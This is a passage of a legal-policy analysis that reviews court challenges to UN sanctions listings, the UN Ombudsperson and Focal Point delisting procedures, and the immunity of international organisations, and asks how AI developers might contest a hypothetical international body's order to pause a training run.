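Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen stranded in Sudan, lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum for more than a year. Canada refused him the travel document he needed to return, partly because of the UN travel ban. In *Abdelrazik v. Canada* (2009), the Federal Court held that this refusal violated his constitutional right to enter Canada. The UN ban did not oblige states to refuse entry to their own citizens, so the judge could order his return without defying the Security Council. He was home within weeks, the quickest practical result in any of these cases, but he stayed on the UN list until 2011.

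Youssef Nada was an elderly businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. Switzerland banned him from entering or crossing the country because he was on the UN sanctions list. According to Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012), this confined him to the enclave for nearly seven years without specific allegations or a hearing. The Swiss Federal Court ruled against him in 2007, and the UN delisted him in 2009. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Switzerland had violated his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy.

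The court avoided a conflict with Article 103 by finding that Switzerland had some latitude in how it applied the resolution, which the court called "limited but nevertheless real" (JUSTICE, *Nada v Switzerland*). In a *Joint Concurring Opinion*, Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012) agreed that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights but doubted that it had any such latitude. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the resolution required states to prevent listed people from entering or crossing their territory.

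The court came closer to a direct conflict four years later. The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi and Montana Management, a Panamanian company he managed. The Security Council described him as the former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Its resolution required states to freeze the assets of those listed and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. The European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) records that the Swiss government ordered about 270 million francs confiscated, nearly all of it in the company's name. Al-Dulimi had asked to give oral evidence to the UN committee, which did not act on the request. The Swiss Federal Court then checked only that he and the company were on the list and owned the assets.

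By 15 votes to 2, the European court held that this check was too limited and violated the right to a fair hearing. According to European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016), the Swiss authorities should have made sure that the listings were not arbitrary. Because the resolution did not mention judicial review, the judges read it as permitting a limited check for arbitrariness, which meant Switzerland could obey both the Security Council and the Convention. This arbitrariness standard is much weaker than the one in Kadi's second case, since a listing can be mistaken without being arbitrary. The applicants had been on the list for twelve years, but the court dismissed their claim for damages.

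### The Bosphorus presumption

However, if an international organisation protects rights well enough itself, European judges sometimes defer to it instead of examining the measures that a state takes on its behalf. The leading case began in 1993, when Ireland impounded an aircraft that Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. Nobody accused Bosphorus of doing anything wrong, but UN sanctions covered Yugoslav aircraft, and an EU regulation put the sanctions into effect.

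In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Ireland. It said that states may join international organisations but cannot escape the Convention by doing so. The court presumes that a state has respected the Convention if two conditions hold:

- The organisation protects fundamental rights at least as well as the Convention does. The protection need not be identical, but it must cover both the rights themselves and the means of enforcing them.
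- The state did no more than carry out an obligation that left it no choice.

An applicant can still win by showing that protection in their case was manifestly deficient. The EU passed the test, largely because people could take disputes about its rules to its courts.

The UN would have had difficulty meeting the *Bosphorus* standard of equivalent protection for human rights. Kadi argued in his first case that the UN's delisting procedure fell short of it, and the Court of Justice found on separate grounds that the procedure offered no judicial protection. In 2013 a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights applied the standard to Al-Dulimi's listing and found that the UN did not meet it. In 2016 the Grand Chamber did not decide whether the UN met the standard, because it found no conflict between the UN resolution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

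An AI body could benefit from this presumption if it let companies challenge its decisions before an independent reviewer, because European courts would then have a reason to trust the result and not interfere with enforcement. They would have little reason to trust decisions made under the MIRI draft. On the second condition, the United Kingdom could not claim that it had no choice about issuing a suspension notice under ControlAI's draft, because the notice depends on the home secretary's own reasonable belief.

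### Would uniform enforcement survive?

The EU Council made the strongest case against these rulings in Kadi's second case. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment, the Council argued that the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace, and that the EU's courts were replacing its judgment with their own. If each legal system set its own conditions, it said, states would no longer apply resolutions uniformly and immediately, and states that belonged to both the UN and the EU might be unable to obey both. In a 2010 article, the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca criticised the first Court of Justice judgment for relying too heavily on the EU's own constitutional order and paying too little attention to international law, which she thought set a poor example for courts elsewhere.

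Biersteker and van den Herik describe fears at the time that European states might stop applying binding UN resolutions if their highest court told them to, and that other countries would then feel less bound. They still think enforcement could fragment if national and regional courts have to provide the protection that the UN does not.

The Court of Justice replied that annulling an EU regulation leaves the UN resolution intact in international law. This is formally correct, but the government then has two conflicting duties. Kadi gave a more practical reply, arguing that states may improve the fact-finding behind a listing and that courts have to step in for as long as the UN offers no adequate protection.

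The history of his case also makes the danger look smaller than the EU Council suggested. The court gave the EU time to repair the first regulation, and the freeze stayed in place after both the 2008 and 2010 judgments. The lawsuits also pushed the UN to improve its procedures. Biersteker and van den Herik connect them with the creation of the Focal Point in 2006 and the Ombudsperson in 2009. They also report that some courts now decline to hear a case until the listed person has tried the Ombudsperson.

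The risk would be greater with AI. A court that released a sanctioned person's bank account would free only the money in its own country, but a court that allowed a prohibited training run would let the developer finish the model there and copy it anywhere. Other states would have good reason to worry about a single permissive court, and might move their chips out of that country or restrict exports to it. International review would therefore be more attractive than separate national reviews, at least to states that want uniform limits.

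### Who sues now

Biersteker and van den Herik count 50 legal challenges to UN listings that courts and similar bodies concluded between 2000 and 2023. Nineteen came before the Ombudsperson began work in 2010, and 18 of those concerned the counter-terrorism list. Of the 31 since then, 17 came from people and entities on other lists, such as those for Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of the 13 cases that ended between 2018 and 2023 concerned the counter-terrorism list.

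The two scholars see this as a sign that the Ombudsperson works, since only people on the counter-terrorism list can go to that office. This explanation is plausible and fits the courts' habit of sending people there first. Some of the decline may also have occurred because lawsuits over the wave of listings after 2001 had already been filed by then. Their count is broader than its title suggests, because it includes several Iranian cases about companies that the EU had added on its own initiative, including Bank Mellat, which was not on the UN's list.

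Companies appear more often in the later cases. Nine of the 13 had a company among the applicants, mostly banks, shipping firms and other businesses connected with Iran. Even with the doubt about the Iranian cases, the later cases are therefore closer to AI disputes than the early cases about individuals.

The most recent of these cases shows that a listing can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of the former Libyan leader, challenged the travel restrictions that the EU had imposed to implement her UN listing. The General Court annulled them in 2021, and the EU Council lost its appeal in April 2023. The UN lifted her travel ban that October, after she had applied through the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support, but her assets are still frozen.

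### A company under AI restrictions

Suppose a technical body orders a pause on a training run in Spain, and a Spanish agency enforces the order under an EU regulation. The developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the regulation as far as it applied to the company. Article 103 of the UN Charter would normally not apply, so the judges would have less reason to defer than they had in Kadi's case. They would expect specific reasons and some evidence for at least one of them.

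The EU might struggle to provide evidence that a pause was justified. It could easily have only a short summary from an international body, as the Commission did in 2008, and no access to the test results. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body shares everything it collects with the United States and China, but no rule guarantees the same access to other states that must enforce its decisions. If those two governments refused to release the evidence, the EU could lose in court even though the pause was justified. For decisions under a treaty to survive in court, the treaty therefore needs a way to give evidence to the enforcing state, or at least to its judges.

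The court's treatment of old evidence would also help developers. It refused to let facts from 1992 alone support a listing in 2008. Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster, and a worrying test result could lose most of its value within a year if the developer has since changed the model or its safeguards.

Developers would also have a better argument than sanctioned people for a hearing before the decision. The EU's judges accepted that funds could be frozen without warning because a bank customer can move money in minutes. A developer that has applied for permission already knows that the body is considering its training run, and it cannot quickly move a large data centre. Inspectors might still need to act without warning if they suspected hidden chips or expected someone to copy a dangerous model before they arrived.

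Other parts of the case law would help companies much less. *Nada*, *Abdelrazik* and *Sayadi* offer little to a company, which has no family life and cannot be confined to an enclave. A company does have property and can claim a fair hearing, as Montana Management did. But the European Court of Justice accepted in 2008 that an important public aim can justify substantial losses even for businesses that are "in no way responsible" for the problem. If a data centre stood empty because its tenant was refused permission for a training run, the owner would probably lose, as Bosphorus Airways did. These cases also offer little guidance on challenges to general rules such as a FLOP threshold.

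The international body might also act directly, without relying on a state to carry out its decision. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints about international operations in Kosovo because it attributed the conduct to the UN, not to the European states that had sent personnel. The Court of Justice distinguished Kadi's case partly because the EU itself had adopted the regulation. If an AI body's own staff remotely switched off a company's cluster, a judge might find no national measure to annul, and the company would have to sue the body itself, which would usually be immune from suit.

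A developer with a strong case could still win too late. Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory, in 2008. A developer would need an urgent order suspending the restriction while the case continued, and a judge who feared an irreversible mistake might well refuse it. Even if the developer won, the court could do as the court did in 2008 and leave the restriction in force for three months, longer than many training runs last, while the authorities fixed their procedure.

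The most helpful rulings also come from Europe, while most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Kadi challenged his separate American listing in federal court in Washington. The judge upheld the listing in March 2012, a few months before the UN took him off its own list.

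## How do the UN's own delisting procedures work?

The Ombudsperson's review got Yassin Kadi removed from the UN's al-Qaida list in 2012, but it did not exist when the sanctions committee listed him. Anyone on that list, which now also covers Islamic State, has the right to request the same review. Most people under UN sanctions are on other lists, which have a much weaker delisting procedure.

### How the Council built the procedure

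At first, a listed person could only try to persuade a government to request removal. In December 2006 the Security Council adopted resolution 1730, which created the Focal Point, a desk in the UN Secretariat that accepted requests directly from listed people. Biersteker and van den Herik explain that its staff forwarded requests to the relevant sanctions committee without judging their merits, and checked only whether a repeat request contained anything new.

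The lawsuits in Europe continued, and in December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson through resolution 1904. It limited the office to the al-Qaida list, which had produced nearly all the litigation and held the most names. The Council also did not want removals from other lists to complicate peace negotiations.

Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, took office in 2010. Resolution 1904 let her question petitioners and set out the arguments with her own observations, but any member of the committee could still veto a removal. She proposed changes, and in June 2011 the Council adopted resolution 1989. Since then, the Ombudsperson's report has included a formal recommendation. Under a rule lawyers call reverse consensus, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless every committee member rejects it.

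### One case from petition to decision

In February 2025 the committee delisted Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman. The dates of his case come from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

| Stage | Time limit | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| The Ombudsperson accepts the petition and sends it to the committee | A listed person can petition at any time | 28 December 2023 |
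| Information gathering | Four months, with up to two more | Ended 28 June 2024 |
| Dialogue with the petitioner, and the report | Two months, with up to two more | Report submitted 28 October 2024 |
| The committee reads the report and hears the Ombudsperson | A few weeks, once the translations are ready | Presentation on 23 December 2024 |
| A recommendation to remove the name takes effect | 60 days, unless the committee or the Council intervenes | 21 February 2025 |

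The petition can be informal, but 64 of the first 112 petitioners had a lawyer. Richard Malanjum handled Dumont's case. He is a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council's Ombudsperson* (2022). An Ombudsperson can send a petition back, as Malanjum did with a repeat request that had no new information.

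During information gathering, the Ombudsperson writes to the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's own state and any others that may know something. He also consults the UN experts who monitor the sanctions. The answers vary a great deal. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply at all, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The Ombudsperson can shorten this stage if the states behind the listing support removal, but every petition from the one before Chekkouri's, in May 2023, to February 2024 took the full six months. (Yassine Chekkouri came off the list in August 2024.)

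The dialogue stage gives the petitioner a hearing, normally in person. Malanjum considers a meeting critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind, but he could not always arrange one. In one case, for security reasons, he had to interview a relative and a lawyer instead. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported that one state had threatened to stop his predecessor from meeting a petitioner on its territory, so they spoke by video.

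The Ombudsperson then has to decide whether a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing exists today. He assesses the information behind any national court judgment afresh and need not accept the court's findings. Because the test concerns the present, he can recommend removal for someone who has left al-Qaida as well as for someone who never belonged to it. But he does not rule on whether the committee was right to list the person originally, so someone listed by mistake gets no finding that the committee erred. The procedure also offers no compensation.

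Five petitions that ended between July 2024 and March 2025 took between twelve and a half and fourteen months each. A sixth took longer because the UN lacked the cash to pay for Malanjum's trip to interview the petitioner, so the committee gave Malanjum two extra months. The sixth petition was probably the one that ended on 9 June 2025, when the committee removed another name after a report from the Ombudsperson (Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reprints the notice), since only one report had been awaiting a decision that March. The petition behind that report was sixteen months old by June.

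The cash shortage also slowed translation of the Ombudsperson's reports, which the committee needs in all six official UN languages. In the five faster cases, the committee heard the Ombudsperson eight to fourteen weeks after he submitted his report.

### What reverse consensus changes

The committee has the same fifteen member states as the Security Council. Before 2011, any one of them could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list unless all fifteen members reject the recommendation. If they do nothing, the sanctions end 60 days after they finish considering the report.

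The rule helps only petitioners whom the Ombudsperson supports. If he recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays there unless the committee agrees by ordinary consensus to remove it. In three recent refusals, the committee decided on the day Malanjum presented his report. Dumont and Chekkouri, whose removal he had recommended, remained under sanctions for 60 and 63 days after the presentation.

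Resolution 1989 also gave committee members a way around reverse consensus, the rule that all fifteen must agree to reject a recommendation. If they cannot all agree, any one of them may have the chair refer the question to the Security Council. The Council then has 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force until it does. Any permanent member (the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France) can veto the decision, so if the proposal were to remove the name, one of them could probably keep the person on the list by itself. The committee's voting rule therefore provides less protection than it appears to.

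Biersteker and van den Herik report that neither the committee nor the Council has ever rejected a recommendation from the Ombudsperson, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson also listed no rejections on its website in 2024. One likely reason is that a government would have to use up influence in the Council to keep one person's bank account frozen. Nobody knows whether this restraint would hold in a case that a permanent member cared about deeply.

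### Evidence the petitioner cannot see

Listings often rest on intelligence that a government will not show to the petitioner. The Ombudsperson may be able to read it under an agreement with that government. By March 2025 the office had 22 such agreements or arrangements, plus one for a single case. The government and the Ombudsperson can settle in advance how the material will be shared and how much of it may appear in the report. Malanjum encouraged states to sign before a case began, because the time limits leave little room to negotiate afterwards.

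The Ombudsperson cannot compel anyone to share evidence, but a state that withholds it takes a risk, because he relies only on what he collects during the review and does not assume that the committee had stronger evidence when it made the listing. Malanjum wrote in 2024 that once a petitioner has answered the allegations, states that want to keep the listing must rebut that answer. Repeating the committee's published summary of reasons is not enough, though a state may explain why the summary still holds. The EU's judges applied a similar rule in Kadi's second case.

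Since June 2024 petitioners have also received the Ombudsperson's full report, with sensitive passages blacked out, instead of a summary, whether or not the petition succeeds. Malanjum described the new version as a nearly complete overview of the information and the reasons. However, it arrives after the decision. One petitioner received it 24 days after the committee refused him, when he could use it only for a new petition, which would also require new information.

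### What the success rate can show

In September 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson counted 102 completed cases, of which the committee had granted 71 and denied 31. By late March 2025, the committee had granted 72 of 105 and denied 33. With the removal that June, at least 73 of 106 petitions (69 percent) had succeeded.

Since nobody has overturned a recommendation, this is in effect the rate at which Ombudspersons have recommended removal. It shows that they were willing to disagree with the states behind a listing and the committee accepted the result even when those states had seats on it. This is a large improvement for listed people compared with the early 2000s.

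The success rate does not show that about 70 percent of the listings were mistakes. Some petitioners may have belonged to al-Qaida when the committee listed them and left years later, and the Ombudsperson's test does not distinguish them from people who were innocent all along. Petitioners are also not representative of everyone on the list. People with hopeless cases have little reason to apply, which probably raises the success rate. But Malanjum thought that many listed people had never heard of his office, so some good cases presumably never reached it. He received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024.

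The average doesn't show that the success rate was much higher in the early cases than it has been since. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) counted 57 successes in its first 74 cases.

| Period | Cases decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| August 2018 to December 2021 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The people with the strongest claims may have applied first, especially those whom the committee had listed in a hurry after September 2001. Later petitioners may have had closer or more recent links to the groups, or later Ombudspersons may have been stricter. With only 31 cases since August 2018, a few unusual petitions could skew the results. Outsiders cannot check these explanations, because the reports are confidential and the office never names unsuccessful petitioners. Malanjum suggested publishing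 redacted reports on delisted people, although he worried that states would then share less information. Even if the committee agreed, the reports on refused petitions would remain confidential.

The record contains little information about companies, because companies and other organisations filed only six of the 112 petitions alone and two more jointly with an individual. Still, 28 entities had come off the list by March 2025, so some petitions must have led to the removal of several entities at once.

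The committee can also remove names without the Ombudsperson, sometimes very slowly. On 21 May 2026 it removed seven people, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). At least three of them were reportedly dead. One, Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, was reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012. The committee completed a regular review of his entry in 2021 but didn't remove it until 2026.

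### The weaker procedure for everyone else

In 2025 the UN's lists held 879 names. The Ombudsperson's mandate did not cover 536 of them (61 percent), which were listed under fourteen other sanctions regimes, such as those for Libya, North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These people and companies could only use the Focal Point.

For a while, it looked possible that the Security Council would extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to people on the other sanctions lists. Researchers had proposed separate reviewers for different kinds of sanctions, because a listing meant to stop a weapons programme raises different problems from one meant to bring a militia leader to the negotiating table. When Council members discussed this informally in April 2022, some worried that separate reviewers would create two tiers of protection, and most preferred to expand the Ombudsperson's role. That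 October, the Council said in its resolution on Haiti that it intended to consider letting the Ombudsperson hear requests from people listed under the new Haitian sanctions. A year later, it referred instead to developing fair procedures, including through the Focal Point. In July 2024, it adopted resolution 2744, which strengthened the Focal Point for all the other lists and so created two tiers of protection.

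Under resolution 2744, the Focal Point is to deal with the petitioner directly. It will spend up to four months gathering information from states, expert panels and UN envoys, then two months relaying questions and answers between the petitioner and the states. It will then send the committee a confidential report setting out the main arguments, and the petitioner should eventually learn the reasons for the decision. The Council copied most of this from the Ombudsperson's procedure, but the Focal Point does not make a recommendation as the Ombudsperson does.

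| | Ombudsperson | Focal Point under resolution 2744 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People and entities on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list | People and entities on the other UN lists |
| Does the petitioner get a hearing? | Yes | Yes, through the Focal Point |
| Does the committee get a full report? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the report recommend an outcome? | Yes | No |
| What if the committee cannot agree? | A recommended removal takes effect, unless a member refers it to the Council | The name stays on the list |

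The last two rows matter most. Reverse consensus applies only to a recommendation, so without one, a single member can still keep a name on the list however well the petitioner has argued. The new Focal Point therefore has roughly the powers that Prost had in 2010, before the Council changed the voting rule. Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that the Focal Point could write each report so that an impartial reader would see which outcome the evidence supports, and that Council members could insist on a formal decision in every case. Both are possible without a new resolution, but a determined member could still block a removal.

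The improved procedure had no track record when Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article. By January 2026, eighteen months after the resolution, the Secretary-General had not appointed the new Focal Point, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed. The older procedure could produce results when governments cooperated, as it did for Aisha Qadhafi.

Wider disputes in the Council may slow the new procedure even after an appointment. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, reports that members failed to agree on who would chair the sanctions committees in 2026. The United States apparently objected to Colombia chairing the committee on Haiti, and a harder dispute over the Iran committee followed. *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* (Gungor, 2026) reports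 that by August this was the longest such deadlock since the practice of agreeing on chairs began in 1979, and that many committees were working below full capacity.

Deadlock harms petitioners less under reverse consensus, because once the committee has finished considering the report, delay cannot block a recommendation to remove a name. The al-Qaida committee removed Dumont in February 2025, before its new chair had taken over. Under resolution 2744, by contrast, deadlock would leave the petitioner under sanctions.

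### Independence and the last word

The Security Council requires the Ombudsperson to be independent and to take no instructions from any government, but the terms of employment do not suit that role well. As Ombudsperson, Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN's budget, and his position became less secure in early 2025 because the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. The Secretariat administers the office, which has no deputy to protect the staff's independence when the post is vacant. Malanjum also wrote that states should not try to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome.

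In June 2024 the Council asked the Secretariat to strengthen the office further. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff, but he thought its measures had not solved the structural problems. In March 2025 he gave nearly seven months' notice that he would resign on 1 October, so that the UN could find a successor without a gap. He also warned a new petitioner that the change could affect the case.

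Defenders of the office can point out that the committee has accepted every recommendation the Ombudsperson has made, including many that went against the states behind a listing, despite the Ombudsperson's weak contract. But the record would look the same if an Ombudsperson had sometimes avoided recommendations that the committee was likely to reject. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could hardly detect it because the reports are secret.

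Another objection is that the Council still has the final say over its own listings. In Kadi's second case, the European Court of Justice held that even the improved UN procedures did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Biersteker and van den Herik agree that the Ombudsperson, who cannot make binding decisions, does not formally provide an effective remedy, but they think the office provides one in practice because the Council has always followed its advice. They also credit the legal scholar Devika Hovell with the best argument for designing fair procedures to suit a political body that acts in crises, instead of expecting the Council to behave like a court.

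This defence is persuasive as a description of the past fifteen years. A listed person who needs their money back cares more about whether the committee will act than whether it has to. But the remedy depends on governments' continued restraint, and they could also end the remedy without ever rejecting a recommendation. The Ombudsperson's mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and a permanent member could veto its renewal. The office would also disappear if the Council ended the al-Qaida sanctions. Biersteker and van den Herik also fear that governments could gradually come to treat the Focal Point as the normal procedure and cut the Ombudsperson's powers to match.

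## Can affected parties sue the international body itself?

People on the UN's sanctions lists mostly sued the states that froze their money. A developer might prefer to sue the AI body directly, but national courts in most countries would dismiss the case without considering the facts, because international organisations are immune from lawsuits there.

### Where immunity comes from

States give organisations immunity so that no single member can control them through its own courts. Suppose an AI body had its headquarters in Virginia and refused an American company's training run. If a federal judge could order the body to approve the run, the United States would in effect have a veto that most other members lacked. Those members might then let their own judges do the same, and the limits on training would soon differ from country to country.

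An international body's founding treaty usually grants it immunity in general terms. Article 105 of the UN Charter, for example, gives the UN the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Section 2 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations is more precise, protecting the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it has expressly waived its immunity in the particular case. Immunity can also come from agreements with host countries and, in some countries, from national statutes such as the American International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945.

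A new AI body would probably have immunity too. The treaties that established the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which have served as models for AI proposals, give each organisation the immunities it needs for its work. An AI body inside the UN would share the UN's immunity. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors act for the United States or China, so a developer who objected to a refusal might have to sue a foreign government, which has its own immunity for official acts.

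A recent American case suggests that treaty immunity can survive even if the host government stops supporting it. Families of victims of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in New York, claiming that it had provided more than $1 billion that enabled the attack (AP, *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas’ deadly attack on Israel*, 2025). The American government at first supported UNRWA's immunity, but in April 2025 it told the judge by letter that it had reconsidered (U.S. Department of Justice, *Estate of Tamar Kedem Siman Tov, et al. v. UNRWA*, 2025). Judge Analisa Torres still dismissed the suit that autumn, because UNRWA is part of the UN and had not waived its immunity (The Media Line, *US Judge Dismisses Oct. 7 Victims’ Suit Against UNRWA, Citing Immunity*).

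One trial judge made this decision, and American appeal courts normally give great weight to the government's reading of a treaty. But the judge relied on a treaty that American courts apply directly, without a statute from Congress, according to Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). An organisation that relies only on the 1945 Act has less secure immunity, because the president can withdraw it by executive order. A body that might stop an American company's training run would be better protected if its immunity were written into a treaty.

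### Another place to complain

European courts have considered whether immunity is compatible with the right of access to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), decided by the European Court of Human Rights.

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British systems programmers who began working at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. Their contracts were always with outside firms, not with the agency. When one of these firms ended the arrangement in 1990, they sued the agency in the German labour courts, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and they lost at all three levels. They also asked the British and German governments to press the agency's council to waive its immunity. Britain did not reply, Germany referred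 them to the agency's internal Appeals Board, and the council refused.

The Strasbourg court accepted that states may limit access to their courts if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. It held that protecting an organisation from interference by individual governments was a legitimate aim. In assessing proportionality, it treated whether the applicants had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights" as "a material factor". It found that they did, because they could have gone to the Appeals Board, which was independent of the agency and could cancel its decisions. They could also have sued the firms that had hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation.

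The alternative did not have to be promising. The Appeals Board heard disputes with staff, and whether Waite and Kennedy were staff was itself disputed, but the court said the board could have decided that question. An AI body could therefore probably meet the test with a fairly modest forum, as long as it was independent and could cancel a decision. Allowing affected parties only to write to the Director-General who had ordered the pause would be much less likely to meet the test.

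In the judgment, the court also warned that states cannot escape the Convention by acting through an organisation, and it later repeated this warning in *Bosphorus*. Lawyers could read this to mean that an organisation would lose its immunity in Europe if claimants had no alternative forum. Relatives of the people killed at Srebrenica made that argument.

### Immunity without an alternative

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town in a UN-declared safe area that a small Dutch battalion was guarding under UN command, and killed between 7,000 and 8,000 men and boys. A foundation and surviving relatives sued both the Netherlands and the UN in the Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune. The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their case in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013).

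The court agreed with the relatives that they had no other way to pursue the UN. A 1993 agreement on the status of the UN force required a claims commission, but apparently nobody had ever set one up. But the court held that the lack of an alternative does not by itself make immunity a violation. It said the Netherlands was not at fault for the UN's failure to provide a procedure and did not have to fill the gap. The relatives had also argued that immunity must give way to a claim about genocide, but the court found no such rule for civil claims.

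The judges distinguished the Srebrenica claim from *Waite and Kennedy* by its subject matter. Earlier cases on immunity had concerned organisations and their staff, while this claim arose from the Security Council's use of its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The court reasoned that if national courts could judge such operations without the UN's consent, individual states could interfere with the UN's central task.

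Maria Irene Papa, a law professor in Rome, argues that the court could have presumed that the UN's immunity rules were meant to respect human rights, and so granted immunity only if the claimants had another remedy. That rule would have been better for claimants, but the judges' hesitation is understandable, because Dutch courts would have been the first to decide whether a UN military operation had failed.

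The relatives could still sue the Netherlands, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men.

| | Space agency | Srebrenica | A refused training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the dispute about? | Employment | A peacekeeping operation | Regulation of a company |
| Where did the body's powers come from? | A European treaty | The Security Council, under the UN Charter | Probably a separate AI treaty |
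| Was there another forum? | Yes | No | Only if the treaty creates one |
| Did immunity stand? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but with more doubt if there is no forum |

The refusal of a training run doesn't fit either case well. Its purpose resembles that of Security Council action, because the AI body would say that stopping dangerous training is its central task and that a court order could let an irreversible mistake happen. But the body would have no Chapter VII powers unless the Security Council itself acted, so its legal position would otherwise be closer to the space agency's. A European judge could reasonably stress either point. The answer might depend on the decision, since an emergency order to halt a run that showed signs of danger looks more like security work than a routine refusal over a missing form does.

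Even a win in Strasbourg would only partly help a developer. Waite and Kennedy's complaint was against Germany, and the court had no power over the space agency. If they had won, the court would have held Germany responsible for denying them access to German courts.

### The duty to offer a settlement

The 1946 Convention gives the UN immunity but also requires it to provide other ways to settle some disputes. Under section 29, the UN "shall make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes, other disputes "of a private law character", and disputes involving UN officials who have immunity. In a 1999 advisory opinion, which the Strasbourg court quoted in the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice said that immunity and compensation are separate questions. The UN may owe compensation for harm it causes, but claimants have to use the procedures that section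 29 requires, not national courts.

The UN offered no such procedure to Haitians harmed by the cholera outbreak that began in October 2010, and some of them sued. The plaintiffs in the Second Circuit's *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) alleged that the UN had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was surging, without testing them, and had then let sewage from their base run into a tributary of the river that tens of thousands of people used for water. According to a court filing in a later suit, *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, about 10,000 people died and close to a million fell ill.

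The plaintiffs argued that the UN had lost its immunity under section 2 by ignoring its duty under section 29. The appeal court in New York disagreed, mostly because of the treaty's wording. Section 2 names one exception, an express waiver, and the judges inferred that there are no others. Treaty drafters who want to make one promise depend on another normally use words such as "if" or "provided that", and the court found no such words linking the two sections.

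The plaintiffs also argued that the UN had broken the treaty so seriously that it could no longer claim the treaty's benefits. The court did not decide whether it had, because it held that private people generally cannot complain about a broken treaty unless a state protests, and no state had. The United States had asked the court to uphold the UN's immunity. The UN may have had a duty to offer a settlement, but the plaintiffs could not enforce that duty.

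In *LaVenture*, the plaintiffs argued that the UN had expressly waived its immunity in statements accepting liability for some damage by peacekeepers, but they lost too. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) reports that Philip Alston, a human-rights expert who advised the UN, called its position on Haiti "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". The lawyer who writes the blog thought Alston was clearly wrong about the law after *Georges*, but agreed that the UN ought to offer some process. In December 2016, Ban Ki-moon, the UN's secretary-general, apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million plan, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

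An AI treaty that copied section 29 would do little for a developer who was refused a training run, even if the body took the duty seriously. The UN rejected the Haitian claims in 2013, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters, so in its view they were not private-law disputes. Refusing a training run is much more obviously a policy decision. The clause would probably cover a contractor with an unpaid bill, and perhaps a data centre owner whose cooling system an inspector had broken.

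### Commercial activity

American law is more open to suits against some organisations, following a case about a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, helped finance the plant with a loan that required the operator to meet environmental standards. Local people said that the plant had damaged their health, surroundings and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without making sure the operator met the standards. They sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters.

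The lower courts held that the IFC had almost absolute immunity. In February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one, as the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 17-1011* (2019) shows. The 1945 Act gives organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) explains that the court took this to mean the immunity governments have today, which has exceptions. The most important exception is for commercial activity. It applies if a case is based on one of these:

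- commercial activity in the United States
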